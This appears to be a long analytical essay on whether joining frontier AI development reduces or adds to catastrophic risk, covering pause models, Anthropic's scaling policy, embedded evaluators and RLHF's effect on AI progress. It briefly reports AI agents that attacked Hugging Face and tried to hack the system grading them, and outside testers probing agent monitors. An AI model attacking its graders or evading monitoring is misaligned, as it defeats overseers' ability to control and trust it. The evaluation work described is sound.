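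The strength of this argument depends on the size of the other dangers. Suppose, for illustration, that nuclear war, pandemics and the other dangers together carry a hazard of 0.002 a year, and that advanced AI would end all of them. A month of delay then adds less than 0.0002 to the total risk. Even on the 10 percent view of AI risk, Gan's early month reduces it by about fifty times as much. The argument gets stronger if the other dangers are much larger or if safety research achieves almost nothing. It also fits a little awkwardly with a transition that might take 18 months, since societies usually need longer than that to turn new wealth into protection.

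If chip production and algorithm research continue while developers pause training, the pause may create an **overhang** of unused computing power and know-how. This allows AI capabilities to jump suddenly when training resumes. Bostrom warns that such a jump could be riskier than steady progress, and that people would have missed the chance to get used to weaker AI first. In his extreme case, the pause lasts until dangerous models can run on consumer hardware and nobody can govern them.

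Gan modeled a one-year pause at the start of development, assuming that safety research achieves nothing and that computing power keeps doubling every six months. The developer resumed with four times as much computing power and moved through the most dangerous capability levels faster. The wait added 0.028 to cumulative hazard, but the faster passage through those levels reduced it by 0.201, so the probability of catastrophe fell by 4.7 percentage points. A steady limit on capability research, also with no benefit from safety research, raised the probability by 5.4 points.

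Overhang helped in this model, but only because Gan makes step hazard proportional to speed. People who worry about overhang usually believe that a jump made twice as fast is more than twice as dangerous, for instance because testers and governments can't keep up. If they're right, overhang could do harm instead. Gan acknowledges this, crediting Trammell and Aschenbrenner. There seems to be no good evidence on how danger rises with speed, so overhang is weak evidence that pausing is bad, but it is a reason to care how a pause ends and perhaps to limit chips as well as training.

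The last argument is that a faster transition could bring cures sooner. Bostrom puts deaths from disease, ageing and other tragedies at 170,000 a day, or about five million a month. If a safe superintelligence would prevent most of those deaths, then for each month of delay, millions of people would die who could have been saved. Bostrom's paper gives these deaths more weight than any other work in the debate does.

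### Bostrom's case for hurrying and then waiting

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. When the only choices are to launch now or never, launching gives people more expected years if (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where x is the probability that superintelligence kills everyone. That holds for any x below 97 percent.

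The 97 percent figure depends heavily on the 1,400-year life expectancy. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy only to 60 years, the same calculation would give a maximum acceptable risk of 33 percent.

The choice needn't be now or never, though, so Bostrom adds the option to wait. Safety work lowers the risk of launching each year, while people go on dying at a rate of one in 40. The best number of years to wait is:

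t* = (1/r)·ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

where p₀ is the risk of launching today, r is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400). If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best wait is zero. Some values worked out from the formula:

| Risk of launching today | Falls 1% a year | Falls 10% a year | Falls 50% a year | Falls 90% a year |
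|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | launch now | launch now | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | launch now | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

Here the wait is longest when the risk is high and falls fairly slowly. A short wait is enough if safety research is very productive, and if it's hopeless, waiting only means that more people die before the transition. The first column recommends an immediate coin toss with everyone's life, which is hard to accept.

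When the risk is fairly low, the formula favors waiting if a year of delay would cut the chance of catastrophe by more than about two percentage points. Under Gan's assumptions, the first month of pause alone cuts it by almost three points, or by about 0.8 points if the full-speed risk is 10 percent. The comparison is rough, because Gan counts loss of control and Bostrom counts deaths. Still, someone who cares only about people now alive, and who accepts Gan's assumptions, should want the early pause.

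Bostrom thinks safety research will speed up sharply once developers have a system capable of general, human-level work. Until then, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Afterwards, they can study the system itself and use it to help with their research. He expects very rapid progress for the first weeks or months and fast progress for about another year, then a slowdown as researchers run out of easier problems. If progress follows this pattern, the best plan is often to pause for some months or a few years after the capability arrives and before full deployment. In several of his scenarios, it is even worth speeding up development of the system so that this research can start sooner. He summarizes the approach as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", but adds that the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

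This looks like the opposite of Gan's result, in which the earliest months are worth the most. The disagreement is about when safety research works best and whether a powerful system is dangerous while its developer is holding it back. In Bostrom's basic model, an AI catastrophe can happen only at launch, so people die of ordinary causes during the wait but face no danger from the AI. Gan gives the unreleased system a state hazard, a risk that continues for as long as the system is held back, and this risk is very large late in his scenario.

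Events in the summer of 2026 support Gan on that point. Amodei writes that the agents that attacked Hugging Face also tried to hack into the system that was grading them, so they did their damage during a test. A developer that builds advanced AI quickly and then pauses before deploying it must be able to contain the system during the pause, and it needs enough time for the pause. Bostrom thinks a leading company could use its lead to pause with fewer side effects than a government ban would have, but he estimates that current leads are only a few months, while the best pause in his model is sometimes years long.

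### Only the living

The mathematician Olle Häggström, who counts Bostrom among the people who most influenced his thinking about AI, called the position abhorrent. His first objection, in *Full speed ahead!*, is that the calculation includes only people alive today, so if everyone dies, the loss of all later generations adds nothing to the harm. Leaving out future people is a striking choice for Bostrom, whose 2003 work showed that even very long delays can be right if they lower existential risk and future people count.

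He also objects that the paper counts people's well-being and mostly ignores what they want. For example, many people want humanity to continue, whatever happens to them. Häggström suspects that an average person would refuse a 1,000-year life if it came with even a 1 percent risk of an AI apocalypse. Bostrom also never mentions consent. Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a gamble, though he doesn't ask for everyone's agreement, which would amount to a ban.

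Häggström's last complaint is about how people will use the paper. Bostrom says clearly that he is exploring one perspective. Häggström calls this a motte-and-bailey tactic, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. Here the bold claim would be that the world should hurry, and the modest one would be that hurrying follows from certain assumptions.

Other readers made similar objections online, and Bostrom answered some of them. He said that he wouldn't endorse the perspective as the whole truth, but that it could be one view in a "moral parliament", an imagined assembly in which several ethical views share the decision. He thinks it's useful to work out one view at a time because ethics is complicated. He pointed out that the title mentions existing people. He added that governments usually care about an even narrower group, their own citizens, and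 that his older papers on future generations were even further from how governments decide.

These are good replies to the charge that he hid his assumptions, and governments do neglect future people. But neglecting them somewhat is very different from treating human extinction as no worse than the deaths of everyone now alive. A parliament also needs members who hold other views. Bostrom had planned a matching analysis that would include future generations, but he said it might never get done. Until someone does it, the paper is a good estimate of how much delay would harm the living, especially the old and the sick, but a poor guide to whether the world should delay. The replies also don't address consent, which no calculation of life expectancy could supply.

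### Would a pause in 2023 have bought anything?

Amodei's view that slowing AI made little sense in 2023 is a claim about m, the amount researchers learn in a month. He writes that trying to learn about alignment from the models of that time was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls today's models an "almost endless gold mine of insight".

Models in 2023 were too weak to do much harm, so in Gan's formula w was close to zero and nearly all the hazard lay ahead. That meant a pause could have reduced catastrophic risk even if researchers had learned very little from it. Amodei is right that a pause would have been nearly pointless only if m was tiny or the lessons would have been useless for later models.

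Suppose safety research in 2023 was a tenth as productive as in Gan's scenario and half of its findings carried over. These figures are invented and favor Amodei's argument. Under these assumptions, a six-month pause in 2023 would have lowered the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 74 percent. The same pause at the start of Gan's 18 months would lower it to about 57 percent. On these numbers, Amodei is right that time is worth far more later, although cutting the probability of catastrophe by one percentage point is still a lot to gain from six months.

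Amodei's account also suggests that m wasn't zero. He says Anthropic has always put a substantial part of its effort into studying and addressing AI's risks. If research on the models of 2023 taught almost nothing about later ones, much of that work was wasted, and he presumably doesn't think so. People could have used a pause in 2023 to set up the embedded evaluators he now wants, draft safety laws, or work out how countries might check one another's data centres, none of which requires a powerful model. This answers his objection to such a pause, which was that nobody could say what they would do with the extra time. He also says that more time for public deliberation is "surely a good thing", and that was as true in 2023.

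Two other arguments support his side better than the bacteria do. If chips had kept piling up during a pause in 2023, developers might have rushed afterwards through the models that are now so instructive. Bostrom also warns that people who see an early pause achieve nothing may refuse a later one that would help. Either effect could outweigh a single percentage point. A study could test Amodei's claim by tracing how much of today's alignment practice began with experiments on models from 2023 or earlier, but none seems to exist.

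## What can a participant improve that an outsider cannot?

Premise 3 is that a person or company can change how people carry out the transition by taking part in it. This supports the argument only if an outsider couldn't have brought about the change and rivals wouldn't have made it anyway. A participant can still earn partial credit for a change that rivals would have made later. If rivals would have adopted a safety practice a year later without an example to follow, the company that set the example has given the world one extra year of that practice.

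Anthropic is the natural test case because its founders set it up partly to influence other companies and have explained how that is supposed to work.

### The race to the top

Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) argued that safety researchers need to work on frontier models, and that this takes an organisation able to build such models while putting safety first. In his essay of November 2026, Amodei described a broader aim of lowering the risk from every company's models. Anthropic would publish safety techniques for others to use, adopt responsible practices that others would feel pressure to match, and tell the public enough about the risks to improve oversight. He calls this a race to the top, meaning competition in which one company's safety practices push its rivals to adopt them, rather than a race to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

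His main example of the pressure is hiring. He writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done this, the other companies almost always become "much more interested" in the practice. He has sometimes seen the same effect with customers and the media.

This is plausible, since frontier companies compete for the same researchers. But Amodei doesn't name a practice that spread this way, and a company can be interested in a practice without adopting it. Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but worries that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic will praise the practice whether or not they care about it, which would mislead rivals. Competition for researchers also encourages only practices that candidates can see, such as publishing a safety policy. Candidates can't easily tell how well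 a company monitors its own models.

Amodei says the race to the top works best for the leading company but still works to some extent for one that is behind. That weakens the case for trying to lead, because being ahead, as he admits, also accelerates the field. A company in second place would accelerate it less but lose some influence, though nobody seems to know how much.

### Research on frontier models

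Researchers can't study some problems until there are models that have them. Before swarms of agents existed, for example, nobody could have investigated how they attack the systems that grade them.

Outsiders can study a frontier model without building one, though. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has done a lot of this work. It reports that in March 2026 one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new weaknesses. In October, one employee from METR and one from Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI.

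Government testers have had similar success. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a program that operates a computer for its user. CAISI first thought the flaws were useless to attackers, but then combined them with a way of hijacking the agent. The resulting attack worked about half the time.

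All these testers needed a company's permission, but they did not have to run one themselves. The special contribution of a careful builder may therefore be giving outside testers access.

METR's study of how fast Anthropic's models are improving shows how much inside access can matter. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that from 12 August to 29 October, METR had access to internal data, including results for unreleased models, and to interviews with staff. METR concluded that the models were improving about twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that anyone who looked only at released models could still have argued that the pace hadn't changed apart from a single jump. Outsiders could not have settled this unless Anthropic agreed to give them access or a law compelled it to.

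Anthropic also controlled what the public saw. METR says the company removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for its conclusions. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish, who accepted that this makes the work harder to check but said the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. If he's right, two parts of Amodei's strategy conflict, because a detailed public account of this risk would also help rivals increase it.

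Techniques are easier to share. Anthropic's best-known one is Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers using a written list of principles. In an essay that Mowshowitz discusses in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei says that other AI companies have adopted aspects of it. He doesn't say there how much safer this made their models. The method also replaces some human feedback with cheaper AI feedback, so rivals had a commercial reason to copy it. Its spread is therefore weak evidence that companies follow a good example, though the commercial motive doesn't make the method less useful for safety. A university with access to a large enough model could have published the same idea.

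### The promise to pause

Anthropic released the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. Anthropic (2026) describes it as an attempt to deal with risks that didn't yet exist but could emerge rapidly. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, explains that the policy defined levels of capability and the safeguards each level required, which Anthropic called AI Safety Levels. If the company couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, it would pause development and deployment.

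Other companies followed. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and by February 2025, METR's list of companies with such policies also included Amazon, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. GovAI says these policies served as a foundation for laws in California and New York and for the European Union's AI Act.

Some of these companies would probably have acted anyway, only later. METR, then called ARC Evals, published its own account of what such policies should contain a week after Anthropic's appeared, so the idea already had a backer outside the frontier companies. OpenAI published its policy three months after Anthropic's, which could have been a response, but OpenAI may have started work on it before Anthropic's appeared. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised governments that they would publish policies of this kind. Given these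 dates, I think it would be too generous to credit Anthropic with the whole trend. My guess is that its example brought the policies forward by some months and gave governments something concrete to ask for.

But version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the costly pledge to pause. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the new policy's argument that responsible companies could lose their ability to do safety research if they paused alone. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

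This explanation is a problem for the race-to-the-top argument. Rivals had copied Anthropic's practice of publishing a policy, which is easy to do. But after nearly two and a half years of setting an example, Anthropic still expected them to keep building if it stopped.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now contains recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap, risk reports that provide for outside review, and an appendix of commitments related to competitors. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz says the main change is that Anthropic no longer commits to not releasing potentially unsafe models if someone else has done so first. He also asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic can't.

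Holden Karnofsky defended the new version in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), speaking for himself and not for Anthropic. He pointed out that the company could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions had warned it might drop key commitments if other developers weren't making similar ones. He conceded that people could easily have thought the policy was more binding than it was. A commenter on the post replied that in almost every conversation he'd had with Anthropic employees about the policy, they had told him to hold the company to it.

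Both accounts can be true, but the race to the top depends on what people outside the company believed, because a rival has little reason to match a promise that it expects Anthropic to withdraw. Anthropic still postponed its next model in November 2026 with no pledge requiring it to, so dropping the promise didn't end its restraint, though it did make that restraint harder for others to count on.

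A written policy is useful even without the pledge, because it gives outsiders something specific to hold a company to. After reading METR's November report, Ajeya Cotra of METR said that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of research. McCandlish said the company would publish an analysis of where it stands.

### Evaluators inside the companies

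In September 2026, Amodei and Altman both promised to give embedded evaluators access similar to that of employees. Amodei wants these evaluators to check that a company keeps its promises, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models.

The details took longer. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic became more open as the talks went on, and on 15 October it announced that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and access to its internal systems. Its other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish.

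OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) give the terms, which differ a good deal from Anthropic's arrangement with METR:

| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
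|---|---|---|
| **Scope** | Risks, incidents and the company's practices | Agreed questions, such as misbehaviour in one large training run |
| **Length** | Ongoing | Short pilots, such as four months for Apollo and six weeks for Transluce |
| **Access** | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk staff, without customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Selected models, data and records, without the internal messaging system |
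| **Talking to staff** | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Apollo must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with staff who aren't pre-approved |
| **Publishing** | No veto; narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public | OpenAI may redact confidential information; Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |

Mowshowitz welcomes the OpenAI programme and thinks the assessors are good choices. But none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which was the evaluators' main job in Amodei's proposal. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

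OpenAI had also dismissed three employees who worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been its technical contact for two outside evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. Another, Mikita Balesni, had watched the auditors negotiate for small improvements in access. He said he asked colleagues why this was necessary after a public promise of employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer. Balesni's experience is a caution for anyone who takes a safety job to change a company, because he could see the problem from inside but couldn't fix it.

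OpenAI would almost certainly have used outside evaluators without Anthropic's example. OpenAI says it has supported independent tests of its models since GPT-4. In early 2026, it joined Anthropic, Google and Meta in a pilot study for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In May, it published *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). The Hugging Face attack then put it under much more pressure. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI saying the November programme also supports its commitments under the White House Accord.

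Anthropic's example probably affected what OpenAI promised. Altman adopted the demanding standard of employee-like access in direct response to Amodei, and critics could then compare the November terms with that standard. This effect is much smaller than getting OpenAI to meet the standard.

### Should a company set its own limits?

Dave Karpf, who has spent years analysing essays by technology executives, thinks the whole approach is mistaken. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he grants that Amodei has a conscience and believes what he says, but thinks Amodei puts commercial ambitions ahead of his concern, since he wasn't worried enough to delay selling shares to the public. Karpf expects Anthropic to revise its proposals whenever they get in its way, and the history of the Responsible Scaling Policy gives some support for that expectation.

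Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf answers that those supervisors are there only because the government requires them, under threat of large fines. He thinks a closer comparison is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company's fraud came to light.

He also asks who will pay the evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He predicts that an evaluator who sits beside those employees and does similar work for a fifth of the money will eventually apply for a job there. If evaluators earn as much as the staff, he suspects the money will come from funders with a large stake in Anthropic.

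Part of this objection can be answered. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, though companies give it access and free use of their models. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it can probably pay fairly well. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic wants evaluators to have no stake in the company and not to depend on it financially, and admits that the comparison with banks is imperfect.

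METR has also been willing to criticise its host. In its May 2026 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) said that the section on automated research didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model, and METR found the sample too small and the questions too coarse to show much about overall risk.

The weaker point in Anthropic's position is that it chose METR and can end the arrangement. The team is also very small, at six people. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell, who works for a security firm, saying that the team will spend most of its capacity keeping up with the company's documents. He notes that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners.

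Amodei answers the charge of self-regulation by saying that he wants a law. In September he asked governments to require embedded evaluators at other frontier companies. Karpf had complained that Amodei favours only rules that impose on rivals what Anthropic already does. That complaint applies less well to Amodei's November proposals for legislation, which would make Anthropic wait much longer than it now does before using a new model to develop the next.

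Others object to the law instead. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Brivael Le Pogam, who cofounded an AI video company. He says Amodei doesn't consider how to control the officials who could stop a model, and that rules written for companies with large legal teams would protect those companies from competition. These are good reasons to write the rules carefully and to keep Anthropic from drafting them alone. They give Karpf's opponents little support, since letting the companies police themselves would also leave power with a few unelected people.

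### Credibility with governments

A company that builds frontier models can give governments models to test and can speak about the technology with authority. In 2024, the American and British safety institutes ran their first joint pre-release test on a new version of Claude. They found that people could trick it into giving answers it should have withheld, as FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* reports. But the American institute had a similar agreement with OpenAI, so it could have started with one of OpenAI's models if Anthropic hadn't existed.

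Anthropic's influence on legislation is harder to judge. In 2025, Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'* reports that Amodei opposed the ban in an article and asked for a national transparency standard. He wrote that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted disclosure policies like Anthropic's, but that a law might be necessary because companies might lose their incentive to keep these policies as models grew more powerful. The 2026 policy change was an early sign that he was right about voluntary commitments.

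The moratorium failed, but a bipartisan group of state attorneys general had also opposed it, so one article by a chief executive may have made little difference. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic has also used its credibility against a California safety bill, SB 1047, by arguing that regulation should be narrowly targeted. He considered the bill very narrow already.

### Spending a lead

A company that is ahead can slow down without falling behind. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei called the six-week delay to the next Claude "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead was three months, the delay used up half of it. Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at spotting misuse.

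Only a company with a frontier model can hold one back. The benefit is limited, though, because the delay makes Anthropic's next model safer but doesn't directly make anyone else's safer. Google, for example, released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

A company that sped up the field to get three months ahead and then spends six weeks of that lead on caution may not have slowed the transition overall. But it has better models to study during those weeks, and perhaps more influence over what its rivals do next.

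### What outsiders achieved

People outside the companies have changed AI development too, and some of what they did binds companies that would never have followed Anthropic's example. Campaigners' clearest success is probably the defeat of the moratorium on state AI laws, which left California and New York free to pass their safety laws. In Transformer's *A deal not worth making*, Shakeel Hashim notes that the moratorium's supporters couldn't get even 50 votes in the Senate. He urges people worried about catastrophic risk to stay in a broad coalition with those worried about jobs and child safety, because voters want AI regulated and a separate deal with the industry would alienate those allies.

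Governments can also use lawsuits to force a company to hand over internal documents, whereas an evaluator such as METR sees only what the company agrees to show it. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, a claim the court hasn't tested.

Independent evaluators have gained access more slowly. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* describes a time when METR had only informal arrangements with companies and was still asking for formal commitments on access. In October 2025, METR published its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) after seeing an unredacted draft of the report, and a year later its staff had desks at Anthropic. METR supplied the expertise and much of the pressure for this access, but it needed at least one company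 to agree first.

The safety laws depended on both companies and legislators. Companies showed that they could write policies for catastrophic risk and still sell their products, which made it harder to tell legislators that such policies were unworkable. Legislators then required by law what companies could previously abandon, which only a government could do. Anthropic deserves some credit for the companies' part, but OpenAI, Google DeepMind or METR might well have supplied a template a little later.

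## How does careful participation speed up AI?

Premise 4 compares a participant's improvements with the speed it adds, and a careful company can add speed in several ways. It gives its rivals a competitor to beat. Its safety research may make products more useful, and its reputation may attract money and researchers that would otherwise have stayed out of AI. Voters and legislators who trust it may see less need for AI legislation. Its employees may leave and start another AI company. Hardly anyone denies that these things happen, but people disagree widely about how much they speed up AI.

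### Fear as a reason to start a company

DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all had founders who worried about advanced AI. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, had written his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence and was an early advocate of AI safety. His co-founder Demis Hassabis has said that as developers get close to superintelligence, it might be best to stop improving their systems' performance and analyse them in detail.

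Google bought DeepMind in 2014. The next year, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that "if it's going to happen anyway," it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes this message, in which Altman uses premise 1 as a reason to found a company. Musk was just as worried, and Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind AI dictatorship revealed in emails from 2016* quotes him as saying that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". Altman also planned a safeguard. A November 2015 email published by OpenAI describes bylaws that would require the board to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity.

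Five years later, Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI to found Anthropic, which promised to put safety first. Musk, who had hoped OpenAI would be a counterweight to Google, had also left. According to Fortune (2023), he now sells a rival to ChatGPT through his company xAI. Hagy (2023) described Musk and Altman as agreeing that AI could wipe out humanity while racing each other to build a superintelligence.

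People worried about AI started OpenAI because they feared Google, and some of them later started Anthropic and xAI because they had lost confidence in OpenAI. Each founder could truthfully say that AI was coming anyway, and each new company gave later founders more reason to say so. A founder estimating how much a new company will speed up AI should therefore include the companies its employees may go on to found. This history doesn't show how much faster AI arrived, since Google already had the money and the researchers.

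### A rumour and a two-week deadline

Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in early 2022. It used the model for safety research and did not release it to the public, giving up a chance to start the chatbot boom itself. Anthropic's *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI* says the company also gave some outside researchers access that year.

OpenAI heard about the project anyway. This account comes from a Reuters investigation, republished by Inside Retail in June 2026, that relied on four people familiar with the events. OpenAI had several chat projects under way and had at one point considered launching an assistant alongside GPT-4 in March 2023. When rumours about Anthropic reached Altman in mid-November 2022, he told his staff to get a chatbot ready as quickly as possible, and ChatGPT came out on 30 November.

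If this account is right, Anthropic's existence may have brought ChatGPT forward by about three and a half months, before the company had sold a chatbot to anyone. Keeping Claude private didn't stop a competitor from reacting to it. Anthropic's restraint did slow things down compared with releasing Claude that spring. But the comparison in Premise 4 is with a world without Anthropic, where the public would probably have waited longer for a chatbot.

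Three and a half months is too high an estimate of how much sooner powerful AI will arrive. The March date was only one option, and OpenAI might have changed it for other reasons. OpenAI already had the underlying technology, and its researchers would have kept improving it whether or not the public could use it. The early release mainly changed how soon investors, rivals and politicians reacted.

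Anthropic launched Claude a few months later. In a discussion of *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety* on the forum LessWrong, a commenter recalled an Anthropic employee recently saying that the company wanted to be near the front of the AI race, so that its research would be relevant, but not at the front, where it would make the race worse. The commenter found this hard to reconcile with the release of Claude, which seemed better than anything the public could then use. This is a second-hand report of one employee's remark, so it is weak evidence of company policy.

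Whatever the policy was, Anthropic is now one of the leaders. Reuters reports that it spent about three years catching up with OpenAI. Around late 2024, Amodei moved researchers to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, because OpenAI had done well with them. In late 2025, a powerful update to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, left OpenAI trying to catch up, and OpenAI put more resources into its own coding product. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the AI-testing company Arena, expects each company to respond to every release by the other with one of its own. OpenAI would presumably have noticed the demand for programming tools without Anthropic, but perhaps not as soon.

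### Safety research that sold a product

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a model's answers, and developers use those judgments to train a second model to predict which answers people will like. They then train the first model to give answers the second one rates highly.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. He considered starting with artificial feedback, but Amodei, then his manager, persuaded him to use feedback from real people. Christiano saw the method as a first step toward supervising AI on tasks that people can't easily judge. His colleagues later adapted it for OpenAI's products, including ChatGPT.

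In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Christiano defended RLHF research against the charge that it had done net harm. He argued that few people will study the deeper flaws of a method nobody has built, and that researchers learn more from a working system than from arguments about one. More ambitious ideas, such as having AI systems debate in front of a human judge, also need much of the same machinery.

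He thought the harm was small because companies could do nearly as well by training models to imitate good answers, and because someone else would have developed RLHF as it became more valuable. In a footnote he added later, he guessed that he had been among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI in those years, but not among the top ten. He put his effect at a few tenths of a percent of progress, which perhaps brought powerful AI forward by a few days. These estimates are consistent, since 0.3 percent of four years is about four days.

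Soon after ChatGPT became a sensation, Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, thought RLHF was nearly the only thing that separated it from GPT-3, an earlier model that had attracted far less attention. He guessed that ChatGPT was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. He also doubted that others would soon have done the same work. The only other capabilities company with an RLHF system was Anthropic, and much of its staff had come from OpenAI.

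Christiano replied that people were mostly reacting to a convenient chat window and to progress they hadn't noticed. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Habryka then estimated total investment in AI at $200 to $500 billion a year, so an extra $10 billion from ChatGPT would be an increase of 2 to 5 percent. Christiano was willing to accept that, and guessed that such an increase would bring forward artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of what people can, by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year. He estimated that the ChatGPT release as a whole brought AGI forward by one to four weeks.

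Habryka thought this money would speed up AGI three to five times as much as ordinary AI investment, because more of it would go to companies aiming directly at AGI. Multiplying Christiano's one or two weeks by that gives three to ten weeks. So by the end their disagreement was much smaller than it had first appeared, and was largely about how to count money.

They also disagreed about how much RLHF contributed to ChatGPT's success. OpenAI had released two similar models, one trained to imitate highly rated answers and one trained with RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons in which the RLHF model was only modestly better. Another commenter had found the first model unimpressive in conversation and ChatGPT clearly better on the day it came out. Neither comparison isolates the effect of RLHF, because OpenAI may have changed the training data as well. Habryka later pointed to Sydney, an early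 version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that behaved so badly he considered it commercially unviable. He believed Microsoft had made it without RLHF, but he was relying on another commenter's guess.

RLHF later became a standard part of training leading models, which would be odd if imitation worked nearly as well. This is some evidence against Christiano's view, but he did expect the method to grow in importance, and its adoption doesn't show that his own work sped up AI by more than he thought.

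One commenter objected that if other people would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work couldn't have done much good either. Christiano answered that doing things sooner matters. That is true, but it applies to the harm as well as the benefit, because safety researchers and product teams both got RLHF early. Whether the work did net harm depends on which group gained more from the extra time, and nobody in the discussion had a way to measure that.

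### Is safety research at these companies harmful?

Remmelt Ellen made a much broader charge in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* (2024). He argued that safety researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic do more harm than good, for four reasons:

- They can't invent general ways to contain AI as fast as other engineers make it more complex.
- Their methods help build products, and their studies of dangerous capabilities give colleagues ideas for new ones.
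- Under competitive pressure, their managers can move them to work they never signed up for.
- Their presence makes the company look responsible, which helps it recruit idealists, lobby politicians and attract customers.

The first reason is the most important. If safety research at these companies can't succeed, almost any added speed is too much, but if it can, its benefits might outweigh the other three reasons. Ellen mostly asserts the first reason in this post, so it won't persuade someone who thinks alignment is difficult but possible.

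Managers can also move people toward safety work, as Anthropic did when it postponed its next model, but they can later move them back.

An 80,000 Hours staff member replied to Ellen that jobs at these companies, including some outside safety, can be the best step for some people. A commenter added that if a worried researcher turns down a job, someone less worried will take it, and the company will gradually come to believe that there is less to fear. Ellen answered that a career advice organisation influences a whole community, so if it stopped recommending these jobs, many people might start to see the companies' work as something to restrict. That is a good reply to 80,000 Hours, but it gives a single applicant, whose choice nobody will notice, less reason to turn down a job.

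### Money, recruits and reassurance

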